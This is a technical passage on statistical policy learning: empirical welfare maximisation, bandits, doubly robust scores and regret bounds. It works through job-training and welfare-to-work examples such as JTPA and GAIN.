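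The search is harder when the class can divide the sample in more ways. Straight lines in two characteristics can divide $n$ people in at most $n^2 - n + 2$ ways. Kitagawa and Rowley listed all 31,154 divisions for 177 people in seven minutes. For 9,223 people the maximum is about 85 million, and with ten characteristics instead of two it is about $10^{33}$. Solvers skip most of these divisions, but Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan still limited their simulations to five characteristics to save computing time.

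Shallow decision trees allow a more direct search. For a single cutoff, the program sorts people by the characteristic and keeps a running total of their scores. In the example with eight applicants, the scores in the four earnings bands sum to +12, +4, −8 and +2, so the running totals are 12, 16, 8 and 10. One pass finds the highest running total, 16, which gives the best ceiling, $t = 2$. A tree of depth two splits people on one characteristic and then splits each group again. The program tries every first split and finds the best cutoff on each side of it, so the work grows with the number of people times the number of characteristics, squared. For 9,223 people and two characteristics, that is at most about 340 million steps, and a third level would multiply it by another 18,000. The policytree package, one of the tools used in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy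 Learning*, searches trees up to a depth that the user sets.

Analysts with bigger problems may have to accept a policy that is only close to the maximum. If its estimated welfare is at most $\varepsilon$ below the highest in the class, the proof of the regret bound changes in one place. The middle term, $W_n(G^*) - W_n(\hat G)$, was at most zero and is now at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$
W(G^*) - W(\hat G) \;\le\; 2\sup_{G\in\mathcal G}\big|W_n(G) - W(G)\big| + \varepsilon .
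$$

*Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) explicitly defines the error from maximising empirical welfare only approximately. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* and Athey and Wager also allow for approximate maximisers. EWM keeps its regret rate as long as this error, $\varepsilon$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

In practice, it matters whether the analyst knows $\varepsilon$. A mixed-integer solver that stops early gives an upper limit on the best possible value, and therefore on $\varepsilon$, but a search that moves only to better neighbouring policies does not. In the eight-applicant example, such a search starting from $t = 4$ stops immediately, because $t = 3$ is worse. The result is 750 dollars per person worse than under the best ceiling. If true welfare has the same shape, that loss remains however large the sample becomes.

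### Learning while treating

EWM assumes that the experiment ends before the policy begins. A contextual bandit algorithm combines the two, choosing each person's treatment as they arrive and learning from the results. Kitagawa and Rowley adapted one called EXP4.P, which keeps a weight on every policy in a class. It draws each person's treatment at random, with probabilities based on the policies' weighted recommendations. When the outcome is good, it raises the weights of the policies that recommended the treatment the person received. The average regret over the people it treats has an upper bound of order $\sqrt{v \ln n / n}$, which is the EWM rate multiplied by $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

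A simulation with 1,000 people per run compared the bandit with a simple two-stage procedure, which treats the first applicants at random, runs EWM on their records, and applies the resulting policy to everybody else. Average welfare was about 1.71 under random treatment and 2.00 under the best policy. The two-stage procedure used 177 people for the random phase and reached 1.89. The bandit reached 1.76 when outcomes were slightly noisy and 1.72 when they were noisier, so it captured between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of the possible gain.

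Kitagawa and Rowley then simulated the JTPA study. They fitted random forests to the 9,223 records, generated 1,000 artificial samples from the predictions, and let applicants arrive in their original order. The outcomes are average 30-month earnings in dollars, minus the cost of services.

| Policy | Mean earnings |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 15,315 |
| Bandit | 15,922 |
| Two-stage EWM, first 898 people random | 16,000 |
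| Treat everyone | 16,508 |
| Best linear rule | 16,676 |
| Best policy of any kind | 17,337 |

Both learning methods did worse than treating everyone. The random phase accounts for only about $60 of EWM's $508 shortfall. Most of the rest arises because 898 records are too few to pick a good linear rule. Kitagawa and Rowley attribute this to large differences between people that education and past earnings don't explain. Even the best policy made the wrong choice for a person 44% of the time.

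The simulation also favours the policy of treating everyone. In the artificial population, training has an average net gain of $1,193, about three times the $385 that Kitagawa and Tetenov estimated from the experiment. With a smaller average gain, a rule that leaves people out would have risked a smaller loss. The set-up also favours the bandit, which sees each person's outcome before the next applicant arrives, whereas a real agency would wait 30 months for it.

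### Letting people choose, and testing policies in the field

The policies so far assign people to treatment by what the agency can observe, but applicants often know more about whether a programme suits them. In *Choosing Who Chooses* (2022), Takanori Ida, Toru Kitagawa and colleagues added a third option, which lets people in some groups decide for themselves. They ran a randomised experiment in Japan in which some households got an electricity rebate programme, some did not, and others chose whether to take part. They then used EWM to assign each kind of household to one of the three options, and found that this produced higher welfare than assigning households by their observed characteristics alone.

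Letting households choose can raise welfare more than enrolling everyone or nobody. Suppose half of the households in a group would join if asked, and the programme would raise welfare by 4 for each of them but lower it by 6 for each of the others. Enrolling everyone changes average welfare by −1, enrolling nobody by 0, and letting people choose by +2. Choice does harm in a group where the households that join are mostly those that collect the rebate without saving any electricity. The agency therefore needs data on a group that was allowed to choose, which an ordinary two-armed trial does not supply. Adding choice as a third option also weakens the regret guarantee, because Kitagawa and Tetenov's upper bound grows in proportion to the number of treatments.

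None of the JTPA analyses used a learned policy to assign applicants. A field test would not have to be large, because it needs only the people whom two policies would treat differently. The linear EWM rule would train all but a tenth of applicants, so to compare it with training everyone, the agency could randomise just that tenth, half to training and half not. Thirty-month earnings have a standard deviation of roughly $16,000. If training lowers this group's earnings by $2,500, a trial of about 1,300 people, drawn from some 13,000 applicants, would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level. If the loss is half as large, the trial would need four times as many people.

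## Unknown treatment probabilities in observational data, 2017 to 2021

The JTPA lottery gave every applicant a two-in-three chance of access to training, so Kitagawa and Tetenov could divide each person's earnings by a known probability. Most programmes have records but no lottery. If caseworkers chose whom to train and favoured applicants with more schooling or more recent work, an agency has to estimate the propensity score from the same records it uses to choose a policy. Unconfoundedness can still hold if the records include everything that guided the caseworkers' decisions.

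### Estimating first and searching afterwards

Kitagawa and Tetenov adapted EWM to unknown treatment probabilities in two ways. Their e-hybrid rule puts an estimated propensity score into the weights and leaves out anyone whose estimate is very close to 0 or 1. Their m-hybrid rule replaces weighting with regressions that predict each person's outcome with and without treatment. It takes the difference $\hat\tau(X_i)$ as that person's score and searches the class for the policy with the highest total score.

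For the m-hybrid rule they proved that

$$
W^*_{\mathcal G} - E\big[W(\hat G)\big] \;\le\; E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\hat\tau(X_i)-\tau(X_i)\big|\Big] + 2\,E\sup_{G\in\mathcal G}\big|W^{\tau}_n(G)-W(G)\big| ,
$$

where $W^\tau_n(G)$ is the welfare one would estimate from the sample if the true regressions were known. The supremum falls like $\sqrt{v/n}$, by the argument for EWM. The average error in $\hat\tau$ falls only as fast as the regression learns, which for ten covariates and a smoothness of one is about $n^{-1/12}$. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 people halves EWM's bound and cuts this one by 11%. The e-hybrid rule has a bound of the same kind, with errors in the weighted outcomes instead of errors in the effects. Either rule gets back to $1/\sqrt n$ if the analyst knows the right parametric formula for whatever has to be estimated.

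Kitagawa and Tetenov proved no lower bound for the hybrid rules, so the rules may do better than the upper bound suggests. The proof of the upper bound takes absolute values, so errors for different people never cancel. This is pessimistic, but not absurdly so, because a search over many policies tends to find one whose errors all make it look better than it is.

### The doubly robust score

Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, the published version of *Efficient Policy Learning*, removed the slow term by using both estimates at once. They give each person the score

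$$
\hat\Gamma_i = \underbrace{\hat m_1(X_i)-\hat m_0(X_i)}_{\text{predicted effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{D_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(Y_i-\hat m_{D_i}(X_i)\big)}_{\text{prediction error}} ,
$$

where $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ are the estimated average outcomes with and without treatment. They then choose the policy in the class with the highest total score among the people it treats. James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao had introduced the score in 1994 for estimating average effects. Zhang, Tsiatis and colleagues had already searched for policies with a doubly robust estimate, but without a theorem about regret.

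The weight is $1/\hat e$ for a treated person and $-1/(1-\hat e)$ for an untreated one. For example, say the regressions predict that an applicant would earn 18 thousand dollars with training and 16 without, and the estimated propensity score is 0.6. If the applicant gets training and earns 21, the prediction was 3 too low, so the correction is $3/0.6 = 5$ and the score is $2 + 5 = 7$. If the applicant goes without training and earns 13, the prediction was 3 too high, and the score is $2 + 3/0.4 = 9.5$. The corresponding IPW scores are $21/0.6 = 35$ and $-13/0.4 = -32.5$. They vary much more because they weight all of a person's earnings, not only the part the regression missed.

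To see what happens when the estimates are wrong, hold them fixed and average the score over people with characteristics $x$. The treated part averages to $\hat m_1 + (e/\hat e)(m_1 - \hat m_1)$, and the untreated part works the same way with $1-e$ and $1-\hat e$. Subtracting the true effect leaves

$$
E\big[\hat\Gamma_i \mid X_i=x\big]-\tau(x) = (\hat e-e)\left[\frac{\hat m_1-m_1}{\hat e}+\frac{\hat m_0-m_0}{1-\hat e}\right].
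$$

Each term is the product of an error in the propensity score and an error in a regression. If either estimate is exactly right, the average score is right too, hence the name "doubly robust". In the example, suppose that the true averages are 17 with training and 16 without, so the true effect is 1, and that the true propensity score is 0.5.

| Estimates used | Regression alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
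|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat m_1 = 18$, $\hat e = 0.60$ | 2.00 | −5.83 | 1.17 |
| $\hat m_1 = 17.5$, $\hat e = 0.55$ | 1.50 | −2.32 | 1.05 |
| True values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Halving both errors halves the regression's error, roughly halves the weighting error, and cuts the doubly robust score's error by nearly three quarters.

Athey and Wager assume that the mean squared errors of the regression and of the weight, multiplied together, shrink faster than $1/n$. It is enough that each root mean squared error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and an accurate propensity score can make up for a poor regression. With the rate $n^{-1/(2+d/\beta)}$ for $d$ covariates and smoothness $\beta$, both estimates meet the $n^{-1/4}$ standard only if $\beta$ exceeds $d/2$. Ten covariates would need a smoothness above five, which roughly means that the average outcomes and the propensity score have more than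 five derivatives. With ten covariates and a smoothness of one, each root mean squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$ and their product like $n^{-1/6}$, much slower than the required $1/\sqrt n$. The assumption is therefore demanding when there are many covariates, and an analyst has no good way to check it from the data.

The problem disappears in a randomised trial because the agency knows $e$. The product is therefore zero even with a bad regression, which only makes the scores noisier.

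### Cross-fitting

The calculation above held the estimates fixed while averaging over people, which is not valid if a person's own outcome helped to produce the estimates. In the extreme case, a regression flexible enough to reproduce every recorded outcome would leave no prediction errors. The correction would then be zero for everybody, and the doubly robust score would equal the regression's predicted effect, including any errors in it.

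Cross-fitting prevents people's own outcomes from influencing the estimates used to score them. The analyst splits the records into several folds and scores the people in each fold using regressions and a propensity score estimated on all the other folds. With 10,000 people and five folds, each estimate uses 8,000 records, and all 10,000 people still get a score. Given the other folds, the estimates are fixed functions, so the remaining errors in a fold are independent across people and can average out. The analyst can use any prediction method, including random forests and neural networks, as long as its mean squared error is small enough.

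### The theorem

Suppose an analyst picks the policy with the highest total of cross-fitted scores. Athey and Wager proved that

$$
\limsup_{n\to\infty}\; \frac{W^*_{\mathcal G}-E\big[W(\hat G)\big]}{\sqrt{v\,S^*/n}} \;\le\; 60 .
$$

The full statement has an extra factor under the square root, which equals one unless treatment effects are extremely large compared with the noise. $S^*$ is the variance of one person's score when estimating the value of the best policy, computed with the true regressions and propensity score. It is large if outcomes are noisy or if some people were unlikely to receive one of the treatments.

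The theorem also requires bounded treatment effects, overlap, and outcome noise with tails about as thin as a normal distribution's. The policy class may grow with the sample, but its VC dimension has to stay well below $\sqrt n$. Decision trees of depth $L$ on $p$ covariates have a VC dimension of order $2^L\log p$, up to logarithmic factors, so the trees can slowly become deeper as the sample grows. For observational data with a binary treatment, Athey and Wager knew of only two earlier bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$. One covered finite lists of policies, and the other assumed that the outcome regressions belong to a particular family of smooth functions.

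### Step one: the noise in the true scores

The proof first treats the true regressions and propensity score, and therefore the true scores $\Gamma_i$, as known. As with EWM, it then uses random signs and chaining to bound the largest gap between estimated and true value over the whole class. Kitagawa and Tetenov's argument depends on the largest possible score. Athey and Wager instead measure the distance between two policies by the share of the total squared score that belongs to people the policies treat differently. They also use Bernstein's inequality, which in large samples depends on the variance of the scores and very little on their maximum.

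They also exploit the fact that good policies are easier to evaluate than bad ones. Write the value of a policy as

$$
A(G) = E\big[\Gamma_i\,(2\cdot 1\{X_i\in G\}-1)\big],
$$

which counts a person's score as positive if the policy treats them and as negative if it doesn't. It equals twice the policy's gain over assigning everyone by coin toss. Changing a sign does not change a square, so every policy has the same second moment, $S = E[\Gamma_i^2]$, and its variance is $S - A(G)^2$. The better the policy, the smaller the variance.

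Athey and Wager therefore divide the class into slices, each containing the policies with regret below some $\lambda$. If $A^*$ is the highest value in the class, no policy in the slice has a variance above $S^* + 4\lambda A^*$. They first apply the bound to the whole class, which shows that in large samples the chosen policy almost always has a small regret and so falls in a slice with small $\lambda$. They apply it again inside that slice, where the variance is close to $S^*$. This second application bounds the largest error by $40\sqrt2 \approx 57$ times $\sqrt{vS^*/n}$, and they round the constant up to 60.

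Slicing matters less in practice than in the proof. In the welfare-to-work data that Athey and Wager analysed, the standard error of the average treatment effect implies that $S$ is about 13, while $A(G)^2$ for their best tree is about 0.006. Because $A(G)^2$ is so small relative to $S$, one can read $\sqrt{S^*/n}$ as that standard error.

### Step two: estimated scores stay close to true ones

A real analyst has $\hat\Gamma_i$ and not $\Gamma_i$. Write $g_i$ for the true weight, $m_i$ for the true average outcome under the treatment that person $i$ received, and hats for estimates. In the December 2018 draft, Athey and Wager split the difference like this:

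$$
\hat\Gamma_i-\Gamma_i = (\hat g_i-g_i)(Y_i-m_i) + \big[\hat\tau_i-\tau_i-g_i(\hat m_i-m_i)\big] - (\hat g_i-g_i)(\hat m_i-m_i).
$$

The product $(\hat g_i-g_i)(Y_i-m_i)$ multiplies an error in the weight by noise in the outcome, so it averages to zero. The square bracket also averages to zero among people with the same characteristics, because weighting the regression's error recovers exactly the error in the predicted effect. This is the IPW identity again, applied to $\hat m - m$ instead of the outcome. Cross-fitting makes these terms independent within a fold, so the argument from step one applies to them. Their variance shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, so they become negligible relative to $1/\sqrt n$.

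The remaining product, $(\hat g_i-g_i)(\hat m_i-m_i)$, does not average to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average is at most the root mean squared error of the weight times that of the regression, and this bound is assumed to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Changing the policy can only change the signs of people's products, which does not affect the bound. The same bound therefore holds for every policy, however many are searched.

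For one policy fixed in advance, IPW with a flexibly estimated propensity score can be as precise as the doubly robust estimate. Athey and Wager think it "far from obvious" that such methods would stay as close to the ideal over a whole class of policies, though nobody had shown that they fail to.

### The lower bound and its constant

For the lower bound, Athey and Wager use treatment effects that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, as Hirano and Porter did, so that no sample is large enough to make the choice obvious. With effects of this size, $S$ and $S^*$ both approach

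$$
S_P = E\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{e(X)\,(1-e(X))}\right],
$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the outcome noise. Athey and Wager state that for some distribution of the covariates, every procedure has a worst-case regret of at least $0.33\sqrt{S_P\,v/n}$ in the limit.

Athey and Wager's proof in the December 2018 draft uses $v$ groups that the class can shatter and that contribute equally to $S_P$. In each group, treatment changes average welfare by $+c$ or $-c$, in units of $1/\sqrt n$, and no procedure can do better than follow the sign of an efficient estimate. That estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{S_P/v}$ in the same units, so it has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-c\sqrt{v/S_P})$, which is 0.227 at $c = 0.75\sqrt{S_P/v}$. They count a loss of $2c$ for each wrong group, and $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.227$ is a little over 0.33.

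The factor of 2 looks like a mistake. A wrong decision about a group lowers $A(G)$ by $2c$ but lowers welfare by only $c$, and the article defines regret by welfare, so the constant should be 0.17. In the smallest class, where an agency can only treat everyone or nobody, $v = 1$ and the sign rule never loses more than 0.17 standard errors, so a lower bound of 0.33 cannot hold. With the corrected constant, it is still true that no procedure can improve on the dependence on $n$, $v$ and $S_P$, and the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a fixed factor of about 350.

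### What the variance constant changes

EWM's bound is proportional to $M/\kappa$, and the doubly robust bound to $\sqrt{S^*}$. In the JTPA data, the standard error of \$329 for the average effect and the sample of 11,204 imply that $\sqrt{S^*}$ is about \$35,000. If 30-month earnings have a range of \$100,000, $M/\kappa$ is \$300,000, nearly nine times as much. If a single applicant could earn a million dollars, $M/\kappa$ would rise to \$3 million, while $\sqrt{S^*}$ would barely change.

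Much of this gap reflects the proofs and not the methods. Athey and Wager point out that their techniques would also improve the large-sample bound for EWM, replacing $M/\kappa$ with

$$
\sqrt{E\left[\frac{Y^2}{e(X)(1-e(X))}\right]} .
$$

Average 30-month earnings in the JTPA sample are around \$16,000, with a standard deviation of about the same size, so this comes to roughly \$49,000, compared with \$35,000. EWM therefore needs about twice as many people to reach the same bound. Subtracting the mean from every outcome first, as Kitagawa and Tetenov recommend, removes most of that difference. The remaining advantage of the doubly robust score depends on how well the regression predicts earnings. If it explains a tenth of the variance, the analyst needs about a tenth fewer people. The practical gain over demeaned EWM is therefore modest for a randomised trial with two weak predictors.

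Neither theorem gives a useful dollar figure. For linear rules in the JTPA sample, $\sqrt{v S^*/n}$ is about \$570, which makes the corrected lower bound \$97 per applicant and the upper bound \$34,000, about twice what applicants earned over the 30 months.

EWM's bound holds at every sample size and for every population that meets its assumptions, but it needs a known propensity score. Athey and Wager's theorem is asymptotic. For any sequence of populations, one for each sample size, that satisfy the conditions with the same constants, it bounds the ratio of regret to $\sqrt{vS^*/n}$ once $n$ is large enough. Because the population may change with $n$, the theorem covers problems that get harder as data accumulate. But an agency with 5,000 records cannot find out whether 5,000 is large enough, since that depends on how quickly its estimates converge. EWM's guarantee would apply to that agency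 if it had assigned treatment by lottery.

### The GAIN programme

Athey and Wager tested the method on data where they could check the answer. California's Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) programme offered people on welfare a mix of education and help with finding a job. Counties evaluated it by lottery between 1988 and 1993. Across counties, the share of participants given access ranged from 50% to 86%, and average quarterly income in the control groups ranged from \$640 to \$1,040. Athey and Wager pooled 19,170 people from Alameda, Riverside, Los Angeles and San Diego and left the county out of their estimates. Because access and income both varied by county, the pooled data resemble confounded observational data.

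The outcome is average quarterly income over the nine years after the lottery. A plain comparison of the two groups gives an effect of \$208, with a standard error of \$28. The doubly robust estimate, using 28 covariates such as education and past earnings, gives \$141 (standard error \$26). Using each county's true share of treated people in the weights gives \$146 (standard error \$28). So the covariates carried enough information about the counties to remove nearly all the confounding, though an analyst with only the pooled records could not have known this.

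White registrants were more likely to get access than others (81% against 76%), and white people in the control groups earned more (\$900 a quarter against \$790), so the regressions and the propensity score had to include race. But the law may forbid using race to decide who gets a place. Scoring and searching are separate steps, so Athey and Wager used race, ethnicity, age and gender to compute the scores and left them out when searching for a policy.

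They set the cost of treatment at \$140 a quarter, about equal to the average effect, so treating everyone gains almost nothing. They compared decision trees, learned from IPW scores or doubly robust scores, with a plug-in rule. This rule estimates effects with a causal forest, a random forest adapted to estimating treatment effects, and treats anyone whose estimated effect exceeds the cost. The figures below, from the 2021 article, are estimates of $A(G)$ in dollars per quarter from tenfold cross-validation. Their standard errors are \$26 in the column for estimated propensity scores and \$28 in the other.

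| Rule | With estimated propensity scores | With true county shares |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-forest plug-in | 77 | 63 |
| IPW tree, depth one | 65 | 48 |
| IPW tree, depth two | 43 | 29 |
| Doubly robust tree, depth one | 68 | 50 |
| Doubly robust tree, depth two | 91 | 80 |

Since $A(G)$ counts gains twice, the best tree raises income net of costs by about \$40 per person per quarter. The estimated propensity scores rank the five rules correctly but make all of them look better than they are.

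The doubly robust tree of depth two has the highest figure, well above the IPW tree of the same depth. Its lead over the causal forest is \$17, less than one standard error of either estimate. The comparison is somewhat more precise than those standard errors suggest because both rules are evaluated on the same people, but Athey and Wager give no standard error for the difference. Changes from an earlier version of the table are a further reason for caution. In the December 2018 draft, with true county shares, Athey and Wager reported \$80 for the causal forest, \$55 for the IPW tree of depth two and \$81 for the doubly robust one. In the later version, the forest fell behind the doubly robust tree and the IPW tree lost almost half its gain, while the doubly robust figure hardly changed. The draft used a different program to search for trees, which may explain the change for the IPW tree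 but can't explain the change for the forest.

The learned rules were also less stable than a single tree suggests. In the draft, the depth-one doubly robust tree chose to treat high-school graduates in six of the ten folds and people with children in the other four. The depth-two tree uses both rules, applying the graduation rule to the 75% of registrants who had earnings three quarters before the lottery and the children rule to the rest.

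### When people decide for themselves whether to take part

Kitagawa and Tetenov defined the treatment as access to training, not attendance. Athey and Wager accept this definition if people will respond to the policy as they did in the trial. But patients may take a drug more consistently when their own doctor prescribes it than when a lottery assigns it. In that case, an agency needs the effect of the treatment itself, and people's decisions to take it may depend on unobserved factors.

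An instrument can solve this. It is a variable $Z$, such as a lottery for places, that changes who gets treated, is as good as random among people with the same characteristics, and affects outcomes only through the treatment. If winning the lottery raises average earnings by \$800 and enrolment by 50 percentage points, the effect of enrolling is \$800/0.5, or \$1,600. Athey and Wager keep the form of the doubly robust score and change the weight to

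$$
\frac{1}{\Delta(X_i)}\cdot\frac{Z_i-z(X_i)}{z(X_i)\,(1-z(X_i))} ,
$$

where $z(x)$ is the probability of winning and $\Delta(x)$ is the increase in enrolment that winning causes. With a fair lottery and $\Delta = 0.5$, the weights are $\pm4$. With $\Delta = 0.05$ they are $\pm40$, the variance they contribute is a hundred times as large, and so is the number of people required. The theorem excludes instruments whose effect on enrolment can come arbitrarily close to zero.

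The same theorem then applies, but only under a strong assumption. The lottery identifies the effect of training only for people whose enrolment it changes, so Athey and Wager assume that the average effect is the same for everyone with the same covariates. Many applicants would enrol only if they expected to benefit, and the estimates then overstate the effect of training on those who don't enrol.

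In the draft's simulations with an instrument, decision trees of depth two improved steadily as the sample grew when the effect varied smoothly with the covariates. When the effect jumped between −0.5 and 0.5, the trees improved little until the sample reached somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 records, when they began to split near the jumps.

### Small changes in a price or dose

Some treatments come in amounts. A shop has charged many different prices in the past and wants to know which customers should get a small discount. Athey and Wager define the value of a policy as the rate at which average outcomes change when the amount rises slightly for the people the policy selects. The weight becomes

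$$
-\frac{d}{dw}\log f(w \mid X_i)\Big|_{w=W_i},
$$

where $W_i$ is the amount that person $i$ received and $f$ is the density of amounts among people with the same characteristics. If those amounts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $s^2$, the weight is simply $(W_i-\mu(X_i))/s^2$. Someone who received more than is usual for such people and did better than the regression predicted raises the estimated effect of a small increase. The policy still makes a yes-or-no decision for each person. It does not choose the best amount, a problem that Athey and Wager leave to other tools.

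The *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Observational Data"* (2021) gives some evidence on how large a sample the asymptotic theory needs. Athey and Wager simulate customers with six recorded characteristics, whose purchases depend on the price and on two of the six. The value of the learned trees rises with the sample, from 0.014 at 600 records to 0.029 at 16,200 in the easier of two designs. The doubly robust estimate of the average effect has a smaller bias than regression or weighting alone at every sample size. In theory, its typical error should equal its reported standard error in large samples. At 16,200 records, even with flexible regressions and only six covariates, the typical error is still 2.5 times the reported standard error in the easier design and 5.3 times in the harder one, and most of it is bias. Athey and Wager suggest that a more careful estimate of the weights might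 help.

### More than two treatments

With several treatments, such as classroom training, help with job search, and nothing, a person needs a score for each option. The doubly robust score for option $k$ is

$$
\hat\Gamma_i(k) = \hat m_k(X_i) + \frac{1\{D_i=k\}}{\hat e_k(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m_k(X_i)\big),
$$

where $\hat e_k$ is the estimated probability of receiving option $k$. Suppose the regressions predict earnings of 17 thousand dollars after classroom training, 16 after help with job search and 15 after neither. An applicant with a 30% chance of classroom training received it and earned 20. The scores are $17 + 3/0.3 = 27$ for classroom training, and 16 and 15 for the other two. The analyst then looks for the policy that maximises the total of the scores for the options it assigns.

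The regret theorem is harder to extend to more than two treatments. Zhou, Athey and Wager explain that earlier work, including their own, codes the two treatments as $+1$ and $-1$, so that the sign of a single number per person shows which treatment looks better. Three options have no such coding, and the complexity measure based on random signs can be generalised in several ways. Kitagawa and Tetenov avoided the difficulty by bounding the error separately for the group assigned to each option, which is why their bound grows with the number of options. Zhou, Athey and Wager instead measure the distance between two policies by the share of people to whom they assign different options, which works for any number of options. They use this distance to show that regret still falls like $1/\sqrt n$ when the propensity scores are unknown, provided the estimates are about as accurate as the two-treatment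 theorem requires.

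## Large and small treatment effects, 2017 to 2026

The $1/\sqrt n$ guarantees hold in every population that meets their assumptions, so the hardest such population determines the rate. The lower bounds use populations in which treatment effects shrink as the sample grows, so it never becomes quite clear from the data who benefits. An agency may face an easier problem. If training clearly helps some applicants and clearly harms the rest, sampling error rarely changes a decision. The problem may also be harder, if the agency must make many separate decisions and the effect in each is no larger than the noise.

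### The margin condition

Kitagawa and Tetenov describe the easier populations with a margin condition, which they took from work on classification. It limits the share of people whose treatment effect is close to zero:

$$
P\big(|\tau(X)| \le t\big) \le \Big(\frac{t}{\eta}\Big)^{a} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le \eta .
$$

The number $\eta$ sets the scale, and a larger exponent $a$ means fewer close calls. With $a = 1$, at most 1% of people have effects smaller than a hundredth of $\eta$. With $a = 1/3$, up to 22% do. If this condition holds and the class contains the first best, EWM's regret is at most

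$$
c\,\Big(\frac{v}{n}\Big)^{\frac{1+a}{2+a}},
$$

where $c$ depends on $M$, $\kappa$, $\eta$ and $a$.

Three examples produce different exponents. In each, a characteristic $X$ is spread evenly between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and the effect changes sign at zero.

- If $\tau(X) = (-X)^3$, the effect flattens out around the crossing point. The share of people with effects smaller than $t$ is $2t^{1/3}$, so $a = 1/3$ and $\eta = 1/8$.
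- If $\tau(X) = -X$, the effect crosses zero at a steady slope. The share is $2t$, so $a = 1$ and $\eta = 1/2$.
- If the effect jumps from $-h$ to $h$ at the crossing point and grows on either side, nobody has an effect smaller than $h$. The condition then holds with $\eta = h$ for any $a$, however large.

| Effect near zero | $a$ | Exponent of $v/n$ | Sample needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
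| No condition | – | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Flattens out | 1/3 | 4/7 | 3.4 times |
| Steady slope | 1 | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| Jumps over a gap | very large | close to 1 | about 2 times |

The agency does not need to know $a$ or $\eta$, because EWM runs the same way whatever their values. The agency would struggle to estimate them anyway, since they describe the people whose effects are hardest to tell from zero.

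### Why fewer close calls speed up learning

Take a policy that treats a share $s$ of people differently from the first best. Each of them loses the size of their own effect. The margin condition allows at most $s/2$ of the population to have effects below $\eta(s/2)^{1/a}$, so at least $s/2$ lose that much or more, and

$$
\text{regret} \;\ge\; \eta\,\Big(\frac{s}{2}\Big)^{\frac{1+a}{a}} .
$$

The noise in comparing this policy with the first best comes only from the people they treat differently, so it is smaller when the two policies are closer. Over the whole class it is of order $\sqrt{vs/n}$. EWM can prefer the worse policy only if the noise exceeds the regret. Because a policy with low regret must be close to the first best, this limits $s$ to the order of $(v/n)^{a/(2+a)}$. Substituting this bound into $\sqrt{vs/n}$ gives the rate in the theorem.

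The argument holds only if every departure from the first-best policy lowers welfare, so Kitagawa and Tetenov's condition rules out populations in which training has no effect on some group. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (Luedtke and Chambaz, 2017) and *Stable Policy Learning* (Barnhard, Opocher and Singh, 2026) use a version that restricts only effects that are close to zero but not exactly zero. This version suits plug-in rules, because their mistakes about people whom treatment doesn't affect don't lower welfare. The regret of these rules is at most proportional to the largest regression error raised to the power $1 + a$.

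### Why no procedure beats the margin rate

For $v \ge 2$ and a large enough sample, Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that every procedure has a worst-case regret of at least

$$
\tfrac12 e^{-2\sqrt2}\; M^{\frac{2(1+a)}{2+a}}\,\eta^{-\frac{a}{2+a}}\Big(\frac{v-1}{n}\Big)^{\frac{1+a}{2+a}} .
$$

A variation on the hidden coin tosses shows where this expression comes from. Most people are in one group with an obvious effect. The rest, a share $s$ of the population, are split into $v-1$ equal groups, and a coin toss decides whether each group's effect is $+t$ or $-t$. The margin condition allows $s = (t/\eta)^a$. Each small group has about $ns/(v-1)$ people, so no procedure can reliably learn the sign of its effect if $t$ is below the order of $M\sqrt{(v-1)/(ns)}$. Setting $t$ to this limit and solving gives a loss $ts$ with the same powers of $M$, $\eta$ and $(v-1)/n$ as in the theorem.

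For a rough idea of the size of these bounds, take the 11,204 people in the job-training study, straight-line rules ($v = 3$) and an earnings range of \$100,000. Without a margin condition, every procedure loses at least \$48 per applicant in some population. If $a = 1$ and $\eta$ is \$5,000, so that at most a fifth of applicants have effects below \$1,000, the lower bound drops to \$25. With four times as many people, the bounds are \$24 without the margin condition and \$10 with it.

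### When the class leaves out the first best

Kitagawa and Tetenov note that having the first best in the class does not by itself improve the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The improvement comes mainly from the margin condition, but this also needs the first best to be in the class, and an earnings ceiling will often exclude it. In the hinge-loss example with three equally common groups, training might change later earnings, in order of past earnings, by +3, −4 and +4 thousand dollars. No group's effect is near zero, yet training the first group alone and training everybody both gain 3 thousand dollars for every three applicants. If the third group's effect is instead 3.9 or 4.1, one of these ceilings is slightly better, and the agency has to work out which. The two ceilings assign different treatments to two thirds of the population however large the sample becomes, so the noise in the comparison shrinks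 only like $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the worst-case regret for an agency that must choose a ceiling.

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, get round this by allowing a policy to leave some people undecided. Their algorithm runs EWM on half the data and lists the policies whose estimated welfare comes close to the winner's. For each listed policy, it makes a version that leaves undecided everyone about whom that policy and the winner disagree. It then compares these versions on the other half of the data, crediting each undecided person with the average of their two potential outcomes plus a bonus $p$. With high probability, the loss relative to the best policy in the class is at most of order

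$$
\frac{v\,\ln(n/v)}{p\,\kappa^2\,n} .
$$

This rate is nearly $1/n$ and requires no margin condition, but the bound is weak when the bonus is small. The advantage disappears if $p$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

When everyone's effect is at least $h$ in size, a bonus of $h/2$ never makes leaving a case undecided better than deciding it correctly. The algorithm can then use a third batch of data to settle the undecided cases, if any two policies in the class disagree at only a limited number of covariate values. In the example, the ceilings disagree about the second and third groups, and the third batch shows that training harms the second and helps the third. The final policy trains the first and third groups and gains 7 thousand dollars, more than any ceiling. But it is not a ceiling, so an agency bound by the statute could not use it.

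### One population and ever larger samples

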